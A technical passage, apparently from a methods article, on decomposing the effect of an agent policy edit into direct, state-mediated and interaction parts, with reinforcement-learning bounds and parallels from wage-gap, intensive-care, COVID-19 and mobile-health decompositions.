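Testing only in the hall would give an effect of 0.05, which misses most of the change, while testing only in the room would give 0.50, which overstates it. The four-way split accounts for both results, because the reference interaction is the difference between the effect in the chosen test and the effect averaged over the original agent's mix of states. Lee's version of the interaction gave 0.27 and −0.18 for these rooms, and each number is the sum of the reference interaction and the interaction term in the four-way split.

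The controlled direct effect is useful when a developer plans to restrict where an agent can go. If both versions of the agent were confined to the hall, the edit would change the average by 0.05 instead of 0.37. If both were confined to the room, it would change the average by 0.50. Neither version of the natural direct effect gives these values.

The main weakness is the arbitrary choice of reference. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, describe the same difficulty in studies of pay, where a category such as industry has no natural zero. In their data on the gender wage gap, industry as a whole accounts for the same amount of the gap whichever industry is the baseline, but the part due to women's lower share of manufacturing jobs changes. It is nearly three times as large when the baseline is education and health as when it is the group that includes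 construction and transport. They see no quick solution, but they point out that readers can at least compare results when studies of education all use high-school graduates as the baseline. People who study agents can get the same advantage by all using the same standard test prompt.

Measuring the mediator too coarsely can also make part of a mediated effect look direct. In *Causation, mediation and explanation*, Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2016) discuss an analysis of genetic variants, smoking and lung cancer by VanderWeele and colleagues. The variants seemed to affect cancer mostly by routes other than the number of cigarettes smoked per day, yet they did not raise the risk in nonsmokers. VanderWeele explains this as an interaction in which the variants matter only for smokers. Pearce and Vandenbroucke suggest that the variants may instead change how intensively or for how long people smoke,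 which a count of cigarettes per day does not measure. Part of the apparent direct effect would then be mediated by smoking.

A researcher can make the same mistake with an agent. If they record only "hall" or "room" and compare how often each agent shows the behaviour under each label, any movement within the room counts as a change in policy. Replaying the agent's full inputs avoids this.

### Differences, ratios and odds

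So far, every effect has been a difference between two averages. A researcher might instead use ratios, saying for example that an edit doubles the rate of a behaviour, and whether there is any interaction can depend on which scale they use. Suppose that B00 = 0.1, B10 = 0.2, B01 = 0.3 and B11 = 0.6. On the difference scale, swapping the policy adds 0.1, swapping the states adds 0.2, and the total is 0.5, which leaves an interaction of 0.2. On the ratio scale, swapping the policy multiplies the average by 2, swapping the states multiplies it by 3, and the total change is a factor of 6. Since 2 × 3 = 6, there is no interaction.

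The order of the swaps therefore changes the direct effect when it is measured as a difference, but not when it is measured as a ratio. The difference is 0.1 at the original states and 0.3 at the edited ones, or 20% and 60% of the total. The ratio is 2 at both.

The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale. If B11 were 0.5 in the same example, swapping the policy would add 0.1 to the average at the original states and 0.2 at the edited states, so the interaction would be positive in differences. But the swap would multiply the average by 2 at the original states and by only 1.67 at the edited states, so the interaction would be negative in ratios. The signs differ in this way whenever B11 falls between the value expected from adding the separate effects (here 0.4) and the value expected from multiplying them (here 0.6). In the original two-room example, the interaction is positive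 on both scales, because B11 is 0.48, well above both the 0.255 expected from adding and the roughly 0.30 expected from multiplying.

With odds, the result also depends on whether the researcher converts to odds before or after averaging over states. The earlier edit that adds 2 to the logit everywhere multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 7.4 in every state. But when the original probabilities are 0.01 in the hall and 0.50 in the room, the odds calculated from the four averages rise by a factor of only about 2.8 at the original states and 2.9 at the edited ones. Ratios of probabilities do not have this problem, because an edit that doubles the rate in every state also doubles the average over any mix of states.

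The right scale depends on the question. Epidemiologists usually consider differences more relevant to public health, because differences translate into numbers of cases. The same reasoning applies to an agent when each mistake does harm. In the example with no interaction in ratios, the edit doubles the rate of the behaviour at both the original and the edited states, but it causes 100 extra instances per thousand steps at the original states and 300 at the edited states. Ratios also fail when a behaviour never occurs without the edit. In the example of the door and the coin, B00, B10 and B01 are all zero, so the ratios are undefined.

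The simplest precaution is to publish all four averages, so that readers can calculate the split on any of these scales. Medical researchers often omit the equivalent numbers. Pearce and Vandenbroucke cite a 2009 review by Knol and colleagues, which found that only 11% of papers mentioning interaction gave enough information to assess it as both a difference and a ratio.

### Choosing what to report

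Many questions already contain a reference condition, and the researcher then only has to identify it. Pearl quotes a court ruling on job discrimination that asks whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same. "Everything else" fixes the employee's qualifications at their actual level, so the ruling asks for a direct effect with the mediator at its original value. Questions about an edited agent can be equally specific:

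| Question | Comparison | Two-room value |
|---|---|---|
| What does the edit add if it acts on one random step of the original agent's run? | B10 − B00 | 0.095 |
| What disappears if the edit is off for one random step of the edited agent's run? | B11 − B01 | 0.32 |
| What does the original policy do differently in the situations the edited agent reaches? | B01 − B00 | 0.05 |
| What does the edit do on a standard test state? | g_1(s*) − g_0(s*) | 0.05 or 0.50 |

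A developer deciding whether to switch off an edit in a running agent needs to compare the agent's behavior with and without the edit at the states the edited agent reaches. Comparing them at states recorded from the original agent would show less than a third of the immediate effect.

Sometimes neither end is the right reference. Fortin and colleagues note that the wages men earn now may not be what women would earn if discrimination ended, so some economists compare both groups with a weighted average of the two wage structures. In their own data, the part of the gender gap that workers' characteristics did not explain was statistically significant when they used women's wages or a weighted average as the reference, but not when they used men's.

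A person who asks how much of the change is due to the policy has not specified a reference condition. Reporting the split in both orders is then an easy safeguard, and the difference between the results shows how much the choice matters. The difference can be small. For example, Giesecke and Jann (2024), in *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences*, analyse a gap of 0.205 in average log wages between men and women. Differences in education and experience account for 0.090 of the gap at men's rates of pay and 0.074 at women's, or 44% and 36%. The interaction of about 0.017 is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 5,462 people. One can reasonably say that education and experience explain around two fifths of the gap. No single figure can summarise the two-room example this way, because the direct share is 26% or 86% depending on the reference condition.

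Biewen argues for reporting the interaction separately. If two people can achieve something only together, he writes, it is nonsensical to ask what percentage each contributed. He applies this to the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006. Changes in what the labour market paid for people's characteristics would have produced about 35% of the rise by themselves, and tax reforms about 25%. Together they produced about 48%, so the interaction was about −12%. It was negative because the changes in pay had moved more people into the low incomes on which Germans usually owe no income tax, leaving fewer people for the tax reforms to affect. When Biewen altered the factors one after another, the share due to pay ranged from 22% to 35% depending on the order, and the share due to taxes from 13% to 28%.

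His three-part formula does not depend on which factor comes first, but it does depend on which end counts as the starting point. Giesecke and Jann show this by writing the three-part split of the wage gap from both sides. Starting from women's wages, the interaction is +0.0165. Starting from men's, it is −0.0165. For an edited agent, the version that starts from the edited end is

B11 − B00 = (B11 − B01) + (B11 − B10) − (B11 − B10 − B01 + B00),

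which in the two rooms is 0.32 + 0.275 − 0.225 = 0.37. Both direct and state-mediated effects now include the interaction, so the formula has to subtract it once. The size of the interaction is the same from either end, but a reader can't interpret its sign, or the other two numbers, without knowing where the researcher started.

Some users need a single number for each factor, for instance to rank many edits by how strongly they act on the agent's choices. For them, the usual remedy is to average the two orders. This is the two-factor case of the Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed dividing the gains of a joint venture by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. (The same rule extends to systems of several agents, although the number of orders grows quickly.) In the two rooms, the averaged direct effect is

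(0.095 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.2075,

or 56% of the total, and the averaged state-mediated effect is 0.1625, or 44%.

There is a good case for averaging, because the two parts then sum exactly to the total and nobody has to choose an order or a starting point. With two factors, averaging gives each factor half of the interaction, and any other division would favour one without a reason. A researcher can also measure the averaged direct effect by swapping the policy on a pooled recording that gives the original and edited agents equal weight. In that pool, 35% of the steps are in the room, and 0.65 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.50 is again 0.2075. Giesecke and Jann describe the equivalent method for wages, proposed by Reimers in 1983, which uses the midpoint between men's and women's rates of pay. It attributes 0.082 of the gap to education and experience.

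But equal treatment does not make the division informative. In the example of the door and the coin, averaging assigns half of the effect to the policy and half to the states, although neither has any effect without the other. Biewen objects to percentages of this kind. Equal weights also describe a mix of states that neither agent visits, so we can't use the result to answer any of the specific questions in the table above.

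Averaging is most misleading when the two orders disagree about the direction of an effect. In the example where the edit raises the rate of the behaviour by half in the hall and cuts it by half in the room, the direct effect is +0.035 in one order and −0.04 in the other. The average is −0.0025, so a reader who saw only that number would conclude that the edit barely changes the agent's choices. A researcher who publishes the average should therefore report both values too.

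## How large the interaction can grow with edit strength and horizon

The choice of reference condition matters only if the interaction is large enough to notice. A researcher can calculate an upper limit on its size in advance from how much the edit changes the agent's choices in any one state and how many steps those changes can add up over.

The usual measure of edit strength is the **total variation distance** between the two policies in a state. This is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, which equals the amount of probability the edit moves from some actions to others. If the mouse would go up or right with probability 0.50 each, and the edit changes these to 0.48 and 0.52, the distance is 0.02. Let δ be the largest such distance in any state.

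For the number of steps, reinforcement learning theory typically uses a **discount factor** γ between 0 and 1, by which each step counts less than the one before. This is equivalent to a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, so runs last 10 steps on average when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. The share of steps that agent j spends in state s becomes

d_j(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(agent j is in state s at step t),

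with t counted from 0. The four averages use these weights, and the score again lies between 0 and 1.

### Ceilings on the three effects

In any state, the edit moves at most δ of probability between actions. Even if all of it goes from actions that score 0 to actions that score 1, the expected score changes by no more than δ. The direct effect averages these changes over the original states, so

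|B10 − B00| ≤ δ.

The state-mediated effect depends on how far the two agents' states can drift apart. Both agents start from the same states, and at each step the edit changes the action with probability at most δ. After t steps, at most tδ of the probability can therefore have moved to different states. The average number of steps before a randomly chosen step is γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. Averaging tδ over the run gives

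½ Σ_s |d_1(s) − d_0(s)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ).

*FR-LUX* (2025), a paper on portfolio management, gives a short proof along these lines. Since the original policy's expected score is between 0 and 1 everywhere, shifting this much probability between states changes its average by no more than the amount shifted:

|B01 − B00| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ).

The interaction is the sum over states of the change in visits times the change in expected score. The change in score is at most δ in either direction, and the absolute changes in visits sum to at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). Therefore

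|B11 − B10 − B01 + B00| ≤ 2γδ²/(1 − γ).

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove a stronger version of the bound on the states, which uses the average distance between the policies instead of the largest. Let P_0 and P_1 be the matrices that turn one step's distribution of states into the next step's under each policy. Their proof starts from an exact formula:

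d_1 − d_0 = γ (I − γP_1)⁻¹ (P_1 − P_0) d_0.

The right-hand part, (P_1 − P_0) d_0, takes the original agent's mix of states and compares where one step of each policy leads. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the absolute differences sum to at most twice the average total variation distance. The inverse matrix equals I + γP_1 + γ²P_1² + … and carries this difference forward under the edited policy. Taking the same step from two distributions never makes them more different, so the series multiplies the difference by at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Together, these factors give

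Σ_s |d_1(s) − d_0(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × (average distance at the original states).

The average cannot exceed δ, so the simpler bound follows. A researcher can calculate the average from the original agent's recording alone. It can be much smaller than δ if the edit acts strongly only in states the original agent seldom visits. But the interaction bound still contains one factor of δ itself, and the researcher cannot tell from the recording how strongly the edit acts in states missing from it.

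For an edit with δ = 0.02, the formulas give these values:

| Discount factor | Average run | Direct effect, at most | State-mediated effect, at most | Interaction, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.007 |
| **0.99** | 100 steps | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.079 |

With the longer runs, the ceiling on the interaction is about four times the largest possible direct effect. These ceilings are not estimates, and they can be loose. The 1.98 in the second row is unreachable because an average of scores between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1. The interaction also cannot reach its ceiling of 0.079, because it is the difference between the direct effects at the edited and original states. Each of those is at most 0.02 in size, so the interaction is at most 0.04 over any horizon.

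The formulas overshoot because adding δ for every step counts a run again each time the edit changes one of its actions. The chance that the edit has changed at least one action in t steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) uses this bound for policies that mix an old policy with a new one, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extends it to any pair of policies. It lowers the bound on the shift in states to γδ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), and the bound on the interaction to 2δ times that. For δ = 0.02, the interaction is then at most 0.006 when γ = 0.9 and 0.027 when γ = 0.99. The second bound is still larger than the largest possible direct effect.

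### A 2% chance of leaving a corridor

Suppose that the original agent always stays in a corridor, while the edited agent has a 2% chance of leaving at each step and never comes back. The share of runs that have left within 50 steps is

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64.

The edited agent has an 18% chance of reaching somewhere the original agent never goes within 10 steps, and an 87% chance within 100, even though the two policies are almost the same at any single step in the corridor.

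An extension of this example with invented scores shows that the interaction can actually reach the tighter ceiling. The corridor leads to a room with no way out, and the original policy shows the scored behaviour half the time in both places. In the corridor, the edit moves probability δ from the scored behaviour to leaving. In the room, it moves probability δ from other actions to the scored behaviour. The state-mediated effect is zero, because the original policy has the same average score wherever it is. With γ = 0.99, the other effects are:

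| δ | Edited agent's steps in the room | Direct | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.001** | 9% | −0.001 | +0.0002 | −0.0008 |
| **0.01** | 50% | −0.010 | +0.010 | 0.000 |
| **0.02** | 66% | −0.020 | +0.027 | +0.007 |
| **0.10** | 91% | −0.100 | +0.182 | +0.082 |

The weakest edit has a total effect close to its direct effect. At about δ = 0.01, the direct and environment-mediated effects cancel, and any stronger edit makes the behaviour more common even though its direct effect is to make it rarer. This reversal happens when δ is close to one divided by the average number of steps in a run, so a weaker edit would cause it in longer runs.

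These results depend heavily on the agent having no way out of the room. If it had a 10% chance per step of returning to the corridor, then with δ = 0.02 the edited agent would spend only 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or 17%, of its steps in the room in the long run. The interaction would be about 0.007, and the total would stay negative. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves more generally that small changes in policy have little effect on an agent's long-run mix of states when it can get quickly from any state to any other, but that the effect can be very large when movement between states is slow. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) derives a bound from a measure of how quickly an agent's starting point stops mattering. This bound stays finite as γ approaches 1, while the 1/(1 − γ) in the standard bound grows without limit.

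An edit's effect also depends on when it acts. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), on training dialogue agents, bounds the difference in total reward between two policies over a fixed number of turns. The bound counts the change in policy at each turn once for that turn and once for every later turn. By this bound, an edit that acts only on the first turn of a 20-turn conversation could have 20 times the effect of an equally strong edit on the last turn.

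### Charging each action for its later consequences

Kakade and Langford also prove an exact formula for the total effect, now known as the **performance difference lemma**, which has no interaction term. It works by changing what counts as the effect of an action. Let Q_0(s, a) be the discounted sum of scores that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and the original policy makes every later choice. Let V_0(s) be the same sum when the original policy makes the first choice as well. The difference, A_0(s, a) = Q_0(s, a) − V_0(s), is the action's **advantage**: how much better it is than the original policy's usual choice, including everything that follows. In terms of the four averages, the lemma is

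B11 − B00 = Σ_s d_1(s) Σ_a π_1(a | s) A_0(s, a).

This follows from adding up the advantages along a run of the edited agent. On average, an action's advantage is the score it earns, plus γ times V_0 for the next state, minus V_0 for the current one. When we discount each step's advantage and add them up, every V_0 after the first cancels, which leaves the run's total discounted score minus V_0 at the start. Averaged over runs, this is the edited agent's return minus the original agent's, and multiplying by 1 − γ turns the returns into averages per step.

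The lemma attributes the whole change to the edited agent's choices in the states it reaches. If an action leads to better states, its advantage already includes their value. Calling the result a direct effect would make the direct effect 100% of the total for every edit, so it can't show how much of the change came from reaching different states. The per-step direct effect, B10 − B00, counts only what each action scores immediately.

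In the door and coin example, the whole effect is interaction under the per-step split, whereas under the lemma it all comes from taking the coin. Opening the door has no advantage because the original policy would then walk past the coin.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a study of imitation learning, uses a version of the lemma with the two policies swapped. This version averages over the states the original policy visits and values actions by what the edited policy would do afterwards. In the door and coin example, it gives all the credit to opening the door, since the edited policy would go on to take the coin. Both versions give the correct total, so a correct total is no reason to trust one version's attribution over the other's.

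### Keeping the original states

To use the lemma on a new policy, a researcher has to know which states that policy reaches. This is expensive for a training algorithm that considers many candidate policies. Kakade and Langford, and later Schulman and colleagues, therefore replace the new policy's states with the ones already recorded:

S = Σ_s d_0(s) Σ_a π_1(a | s) A_0(s, a).

This is the **surrogate objective**, written here as a predicted change in the average score. It uses only the original states, but it differs from B10 − B00 because the advantages include later consequences. It equals the direct effect plus an approximation to the state-mediated effect that assumes the original policy resumes after each changed action. The approximation leaves out the interaction and any part of the state-mediated effect that requires two or more changed actions.

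Schulman and colleagues explain the size of the error by imagining both policies run with the same random numbers. The policies can then choose the same action at least a fraction 1 − δ of the time. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement in a run but not for later ones, so an error requires at least two disagreements, and the chance of two is of order δ². For small edits, halving δ roughly halves the predicted change but quarters the error bound. *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020) derives the surrogate as the first term of a series whose later terms multiply changes in policy at different steps. The interaction arises in the same way, when an earlier change takes the agent to a new state where the edit changes its behaviour again.

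Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, keeps each update small by following the old policy on most steps and a new one on the rest. They calculate how large the new policy's share can be if every update must improve performance. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that the new policy's average advantage at the states the old policy visits, on a per-step scale, is a tenth of the maximum reward. Their formula then gives the new policy a share of one step in 4,000.

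Schulman and colleagues' bound applies to any two policies. For the discounted sum of scores, the surrogate's error is at most

4εγδ²/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action. For an average of scores between 0 and 1, a similar argument gives a ceiling of 2γδ²/(1 − γ)². This is the simple interaction ceiling divided by 1 − γ once more, because the surrogate can misjudge each action's whole future as well as its immediate score. With δ = 0.02, the ceiling is 0.07 at γ = 0.9 but 7.9 at γ = 0.99, which is useless for an average that cannot exceed 1.

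Researchers who train language models have the same difficulty. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces 1/(1 − γ) with the response length T, since language models are usually trained without discounting. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the classical error bounds grow with T² and so guarantee nothing for long responses. It derives tighter bounds, the best of which grows in proportion to T.

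In practice, training works with much larger steps than the theory guarantees. Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty their bound recommends would make updates very small, so they instead capped a different measure of the average change in policy. In their simulated swimming and walking tasks, where γ was 0.99, this cap allows an average total variation distance of up to 0.07 per update, by an inequality that Achiam and colleagues use. The method still tended to improve the policy steadily. This is good evidence that the worst case is uncommon in training. It is weaker evidence about edits, because the algorithm selects updates that the surrogate predicts will help, and nobody selects a steering vector that way.

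### When the interaction is safe to ignore

The simple ceiling on the interaction stays below 0.01 if δ is at most 2.4% with γ = 0.9, or 0.7% with γ = 0.99. A researcher who considers a difference of 0.01 unimportant can then report the two effects and leave out the interaction. But the direct effect may be far below its ceiling of δ, for example because the edit raises the score in some states and lowers it in others. Even a tiny interaction can then make up most of the total, so the researcher has to compare the interaction with the measured effects.

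For an edit this weak, the surrogate also predicts the total well. Online platforms use the same idea to analyse experiments in which treating one customer affects what is left for the next. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the usual comparison of immediate outcomes with a comparison of Q-values, which include later consequences. The bias of the resulting estimate is of second order in the treatment's impact. A follow-up, *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023), shows that researchers can remove higher orders of bias, but only by accepting noisier estimates.

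Many activation edits are probably too strong for these bounds to help. An edit that adds 2 to an action's logit can raise that action's probability from 0.27 to 0.73, a total variation distance of 0.46. To keep the distance below 0.02 whatever the starting probability, the edit can add at most 0.08. With δ = 0.46, even the cap of 2δ allows an interaction of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researcher then has to run the edited agent and calculate the interaction from all four averages.

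## Recorded data from patients, countries and mobile-health users

Agent researchers can obtain all four averages by running both versions of the agent and replaying the recordings. Demographers and economists have used the same arithmetic since the 1950s to compare groups of people, usually with only recorded data. The make-up of each group takes the place of the states, and the rule linking a person's characteristics to an outcome takes the place of the policy. Their results show how often the choice of reference changes a conclusion in real data.

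### Composition and rates

One town can have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for calculating how much of the difference comes from each source. She offered two versions, as *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) recounts. One has a part for composition and a part for rates, each calculated at the average of the two groups. The other adds a part for the interaction between the difference in composition and the difference in rates, which makes it the three-way decomposition applied to people.

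In 1973, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version that uses regression to explain wage gaps. The researcher fits a separate regression to each group, then uses one group's regression to predict outcomes for the other group's members. The mean of these predictions is a crossed average, like B10 or B01. Regression can also handle characteristics that don't fall into a few categories, such as years of experience.

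Many researchers now call the whole approach the **Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition**. Oaxaca and Sierminska consider the joint name misleading because Kitagawa's method is a special case. It matches the regression method only when the outcome is yes or no, every characteristic is categorical, and the regressions are linear. Kitagawa's method has the advantage of needing only the share of people in each category and the outcome rate there, not individual records.

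Economists call the part due to composition "explained" and the remainder "unexplained". The remainder includes the influence of anything the researcher did not record. The **reference group** is the one whose outcome rule the researcher uses to value the difference in composition. If group K stands for the original agent and group H for the edited one, the terms match as follows:

| | K as reference | H as reference |
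|---|---|---|
| **Explained part** | B01 − B00 | B11 − B10 |
| **Unexplained part** | B11 − B01 | B10 − B00 |

Each column is one of the two exact splits, so the two explained parts differ by the interaction term.

The decomposition describes a gap but doesn't show what caused it. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, contrasts the method with mediation analysis, which assumes that the mediator lies on the causal path from exposure to outcome. The decomposition doesn't assume this, so even if differences in income "explain" part of a gap in mental health, raising incomes would not necessarily close that part.

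### Men and women in intensive care

Economists have long known that the two references give different numbers. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether they also give opposite conclusions. The study compared hospital deaths between men and women, using records of 3,429 intensive-care patients. The characteristics were age, type of intensive care unit, and heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output at admission.

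They built 139 subsets of these records that an analyst might plausibly have. Some cover one quartile of a measurement or one age band, and 100 are random samples of either 50% or 30% of the patients. In each subset they calculated both parts of the gap with both references, using five models to predict death. Four were linear regression, logistic regression, and two more flexible models, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The fifth was TabPFN, a transformer with 25 million parameters that its developers trained in advance to make predictions from tables of examples.

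A sign flip means that the explained or unexplained part is positive with one reference and negative with the other. Quintero and colleagues call a flip significant if at least one of the two estimates differs significantly from zero. The table counts the subsets with each kind of flip:

| Model | Any flip | Significant at 5% | Explained part flips | Unexplained part flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
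| **Linear regression** | 27 | 2 | 11 | 17 |
| **Logistic regression** | 29 | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| **Neural network** | 62 | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| **XGBoost** | 62 | 10 | 33 | 47 |
| **TabPFN** | 76 | 19 | 33 | 56 |

The two references therefore gave opposite signs in 19% of subsets with linear regression and 55% with TabPFN. Two analysts who each reported a different reference could easily have contradicted each other. The significant flips are weaker evidence than their name suggests, because one of the two estimates may be indistinguishable from zero. The subsets also overlap heavily, so they are not 139 independent tests.

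One subset contains the 816 patients whose heart rate lay between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's, although a gap of this size could be chance in a sample this small. Linear regression gives these splits:

| Reference | Explained | Unexplained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| **Men** | −0.007 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

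The men's condition at admission appears to put them at higher risk when women are the reference, but to protect them slightly when men are. The first result might lead a doctor to look for causes before admission. With women as the original group, the three-way decomposition is 0.042 from the outcome rule, 0.021 from composition and −0.028 from the interaction.

The disagreement arises because the regression coefficients differ between men and women. The men in this subset were on average 3.9 years older than the women. Among the women, each extra year went with a rise of 0.39 percentage points in the risk of death, so the age difference adds 0.015 to the explained part. Among the men, age made almost no difference to the risk, so it adds nothing. The men also had slightly higher temperatures. A higher temperature went with slightly higher mortality among women but lower mortality among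 men, which subtracts 0.008 when the men's coefficients are used.

Only the 0.021 is clearly different from zero. The −0.007 has a standard error of 0.011, so the true value could well be positive. The evidence that the two values differ is somewhat stronger, since their difference, 0.028, is about twice its standard error. That calculation assumes their errors are independent, which is only roughly true.

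The choice of model matters as much here as the choice of reference. The interaction is the explained part with men as reference minus the explained part with women as reference. For the same 816 patients, it is −0.028 with linear regression and −0.032 with logistic regression, but +0.011 with TabPFN, +0.025 with XGBoost and +0.052 with the neural network. Nobody can observe how a man would have fared under the women's outcome rule, so the analyst has to estimate it, and the estimate depends on the model. Replaying an agent's recording avoids this problem.

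### Are the flips only estimation errors?

Quintero and colleagues argue that small samples and badly fitting models do not fully explain the flips. In one of their examples, they chose the true relationships themselves, so there is nothing to estimate. The example compares systolic blood pressure in group H, which has good access to care, and group K, which does not. The average body mass index (BMI) is 25 in H and 27 in K. Blood pressure averages 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI in H and 100.0 + 1.4 × BMI in K. With K as the original group,

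B00 = 100.0 + 1.4 × 27 = 137.8,

B10 = 110.4 + 1.0 × 27 = 137.4,

B01 = 100.0 + 1.4 × 25 = 135.0,

B11 = 110.4 + 1.0 × 25 = 135.4.

Switching from K's rule to H's rule lowers the average by 0.4 at K's weights and raises it by 0.4 at H's. The two lines cross at a BMI of 26, halfway between the group averages. The interaction is +0.8, twice the size of either direct effect. The direct effect can therefore change sign without sampling error or a misspecified model, but we cannot tell from these invented numbers how often that happens.

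Quintero and colleagues also prove that flips do not require specially chosen coefficients. They rescale the characteristics and treat every combination of coefficients within a symmetric range as equally likely. Under linear regression, the explained part flips in exactly half of cases. The proportion of cases in which the unexplained part flips approaches half as the number of characteristics grows.

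The result for the explained part resembles tossing two coins, since two independent numbers that are each as likely to be positive as negative have opposite signs half the time. Real coefficients are not independent, because a symptom that raises the risk of death among men usually raises it among women too. Quintero and colleagues point out that this could explain why the explained part flipped in only 11 of the 139 subsets with linear regression. Their proofs don't cover the flexible models, so noise from fitting those models to small groups may account for some of the higher counts those models produced.

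Quintero and colleagues also found flips in a much larger dataset, US Census records of 871,849 full-time workers. They compared incomes by race, sex or place of birth within single states and industries. Linear regression produced flips in 35 of 217 comparisons, 11 of them significant at 5%. Boosted decision trees produced 29, so a more flexible model does not always produce more flips. When the outcome was having health insurance, linear regression produced flips in 60 of 183 comparisons, 33 of them significant. They recommend always reporting both references.

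### Age and deaths from COVID-19

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* applies Pearl's definitions to early reports from China and Italy. The **case fatality rate**, the share of confirmed cases that end in death, was 2.3% in a Chinese study from 17 February 2020 and 4.4% in an Italian report from 9 March. Yet Italy had the lower rate in every age group in which anyone had died. This is **Simpson's paradox**, in which comparing totals gives the opposite result from comparing within subgroups. Italy's patients were much older, with 41% of confirmed cases aged 70 or over, compared with 12% in China.

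Here the country takes the place of the edit and the patient's age is the mediator. The counts of cases and deaths in the paper's appendix are enough to calculate all four averages:

| | China's age mix | Italy's age mix |
|---|---|---|
| **China's fatality rates** | B00 = 2.29% | B01 = 5.56% |
| **Italy's fatality rates** | B10 = 1.53% | B11 = 4.45% |

The paper reports a total effect of 2.2 percentage points, a direct effect of −0.8 and an age-mediated effect of 3.3. This leaves an interaction of −0.3, or about −0.35 before rounding. The interaction is negative because Italy had more old patients, and its fatality rate was further below China's among them. The gap was about 1.6 percentage points for patients aged 70 or over and 0.3 for those in their forties.

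The direct effect is −0.76 points with China's age mix as the reference and −1.11 with Italy's. The choice of reference cannot change its sign, because no age group had a higher rate in Italy. The interaction is negative in points but positive in ratios, because Italy's rates reduce deaths by 33% at China's age mix and by only 20% at Italy's.

The researchers repeated the comparison with roughly weekly Italian reports over eleven weeks, keeping the Chinese data fixed. The total effect rose from 2.2 to 9.5 points in three weeks and eventually reached 11.4. The age-mediated effect stayed between 3 and 3.5 points throughout, so nearly all of the increase came from changes in Italy's fatality rates. The direct effect turned positive in mid-March, around the time of reports that hospitals in northern Italy were close to collapse. In the last week, subtracting the age-mediated effect from the total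 leaves about 8 points, which is the direct effect at Italy's age mix.

The paper treats the link to the hospitals as speculation. Some of the rise may also come from the delay between infection and death. Early in an outbreak, many recorded patients have not yet recovered or died, so the case fatality rate can go up later even if treatment stays the same.

The paper also compares eleven countries and the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship with an outbreak on board. Comparing each pair in both directions gives 132 results. In 64 of these, the direct and age-mediated effects have opposite signs, so the total may give a poor idea of how well one country treats its patients compared with the other. Both effects use the same reference country, so these opposite signs differ from the sign flips in the intensive-care data.

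Changing the reference does reverse a sign in the appendix's smaller dataset from Lombardy. The dataset covers the death rate among all infected people, including those without symptoms, before and after 16 March 2020. The total effect is −1.63 points, the direct effect −1.57 and the age-mediated effect +0.18, which leaves an interaction of −0.24. With the later death rates as the reference, the age-mediated effect includes the interaction and becomes −0.06.

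After 16 March, people aged 80 or over made up a larger share of infections, while those in their fifties, sixties and seventies made up a smaller share. The death rate in the oldest group also fell from 30% to 8%, so its larger share no longer raised the overall death rate by more than the other groups' smaller shares lowered it. The two periods include only 155 infected people aged 80 or over, so this reversal may be due to chance.

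Reading any of these splits as causal requires strong assumptions. The paper assumes that no unrecorded factor influences more than one of country, age and death. It also warns that confirmed cases depend on who gets tested. On the *Diamond Princess*, doctors ran 3,063 tests among 3,711 people, and 318 of the 619 detected cases had no symptoms. A country that tested only people with severe symptoms would have missed most such cases and reported a higher fatality rate, even with the same disease and care. The decomposition would count that difference as a direct effect.

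### Daily notifications to medical interns

The Intern Health Study is a closer parallel to an edited agent than comparisons by country or sex, because it involved a policy that chose actions day after day. The study followed 1,565 medical interns for six months and, each day, sent each intern a phone notification with probability 0.75. Some messages suggested taking a break, for example, and others summarised recent activity or sleep. The study recorded each intern's mood score, step count and hours of sleep.

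*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats the rule for sending notifications as a policy and the previous day's mood as the state. The original policy never sends any, and the new one sends them at random, as in the study. The score is the day's mood.

They divide the total effect by time. To find the immediate effect, they let the new policy act on all earlier days and compare the two policies only on the current day. Both policies then act at the new policy's states, so the immediate effect is B11 − B01. To find the delayed effect, they apply the original policy on the current day and compare what happens when either policy has acted before. This is the state-mediated effect with the original policy, B01 − B00. Therefore

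B11 − B00 = (B11 − B01) + (B01 − B00).

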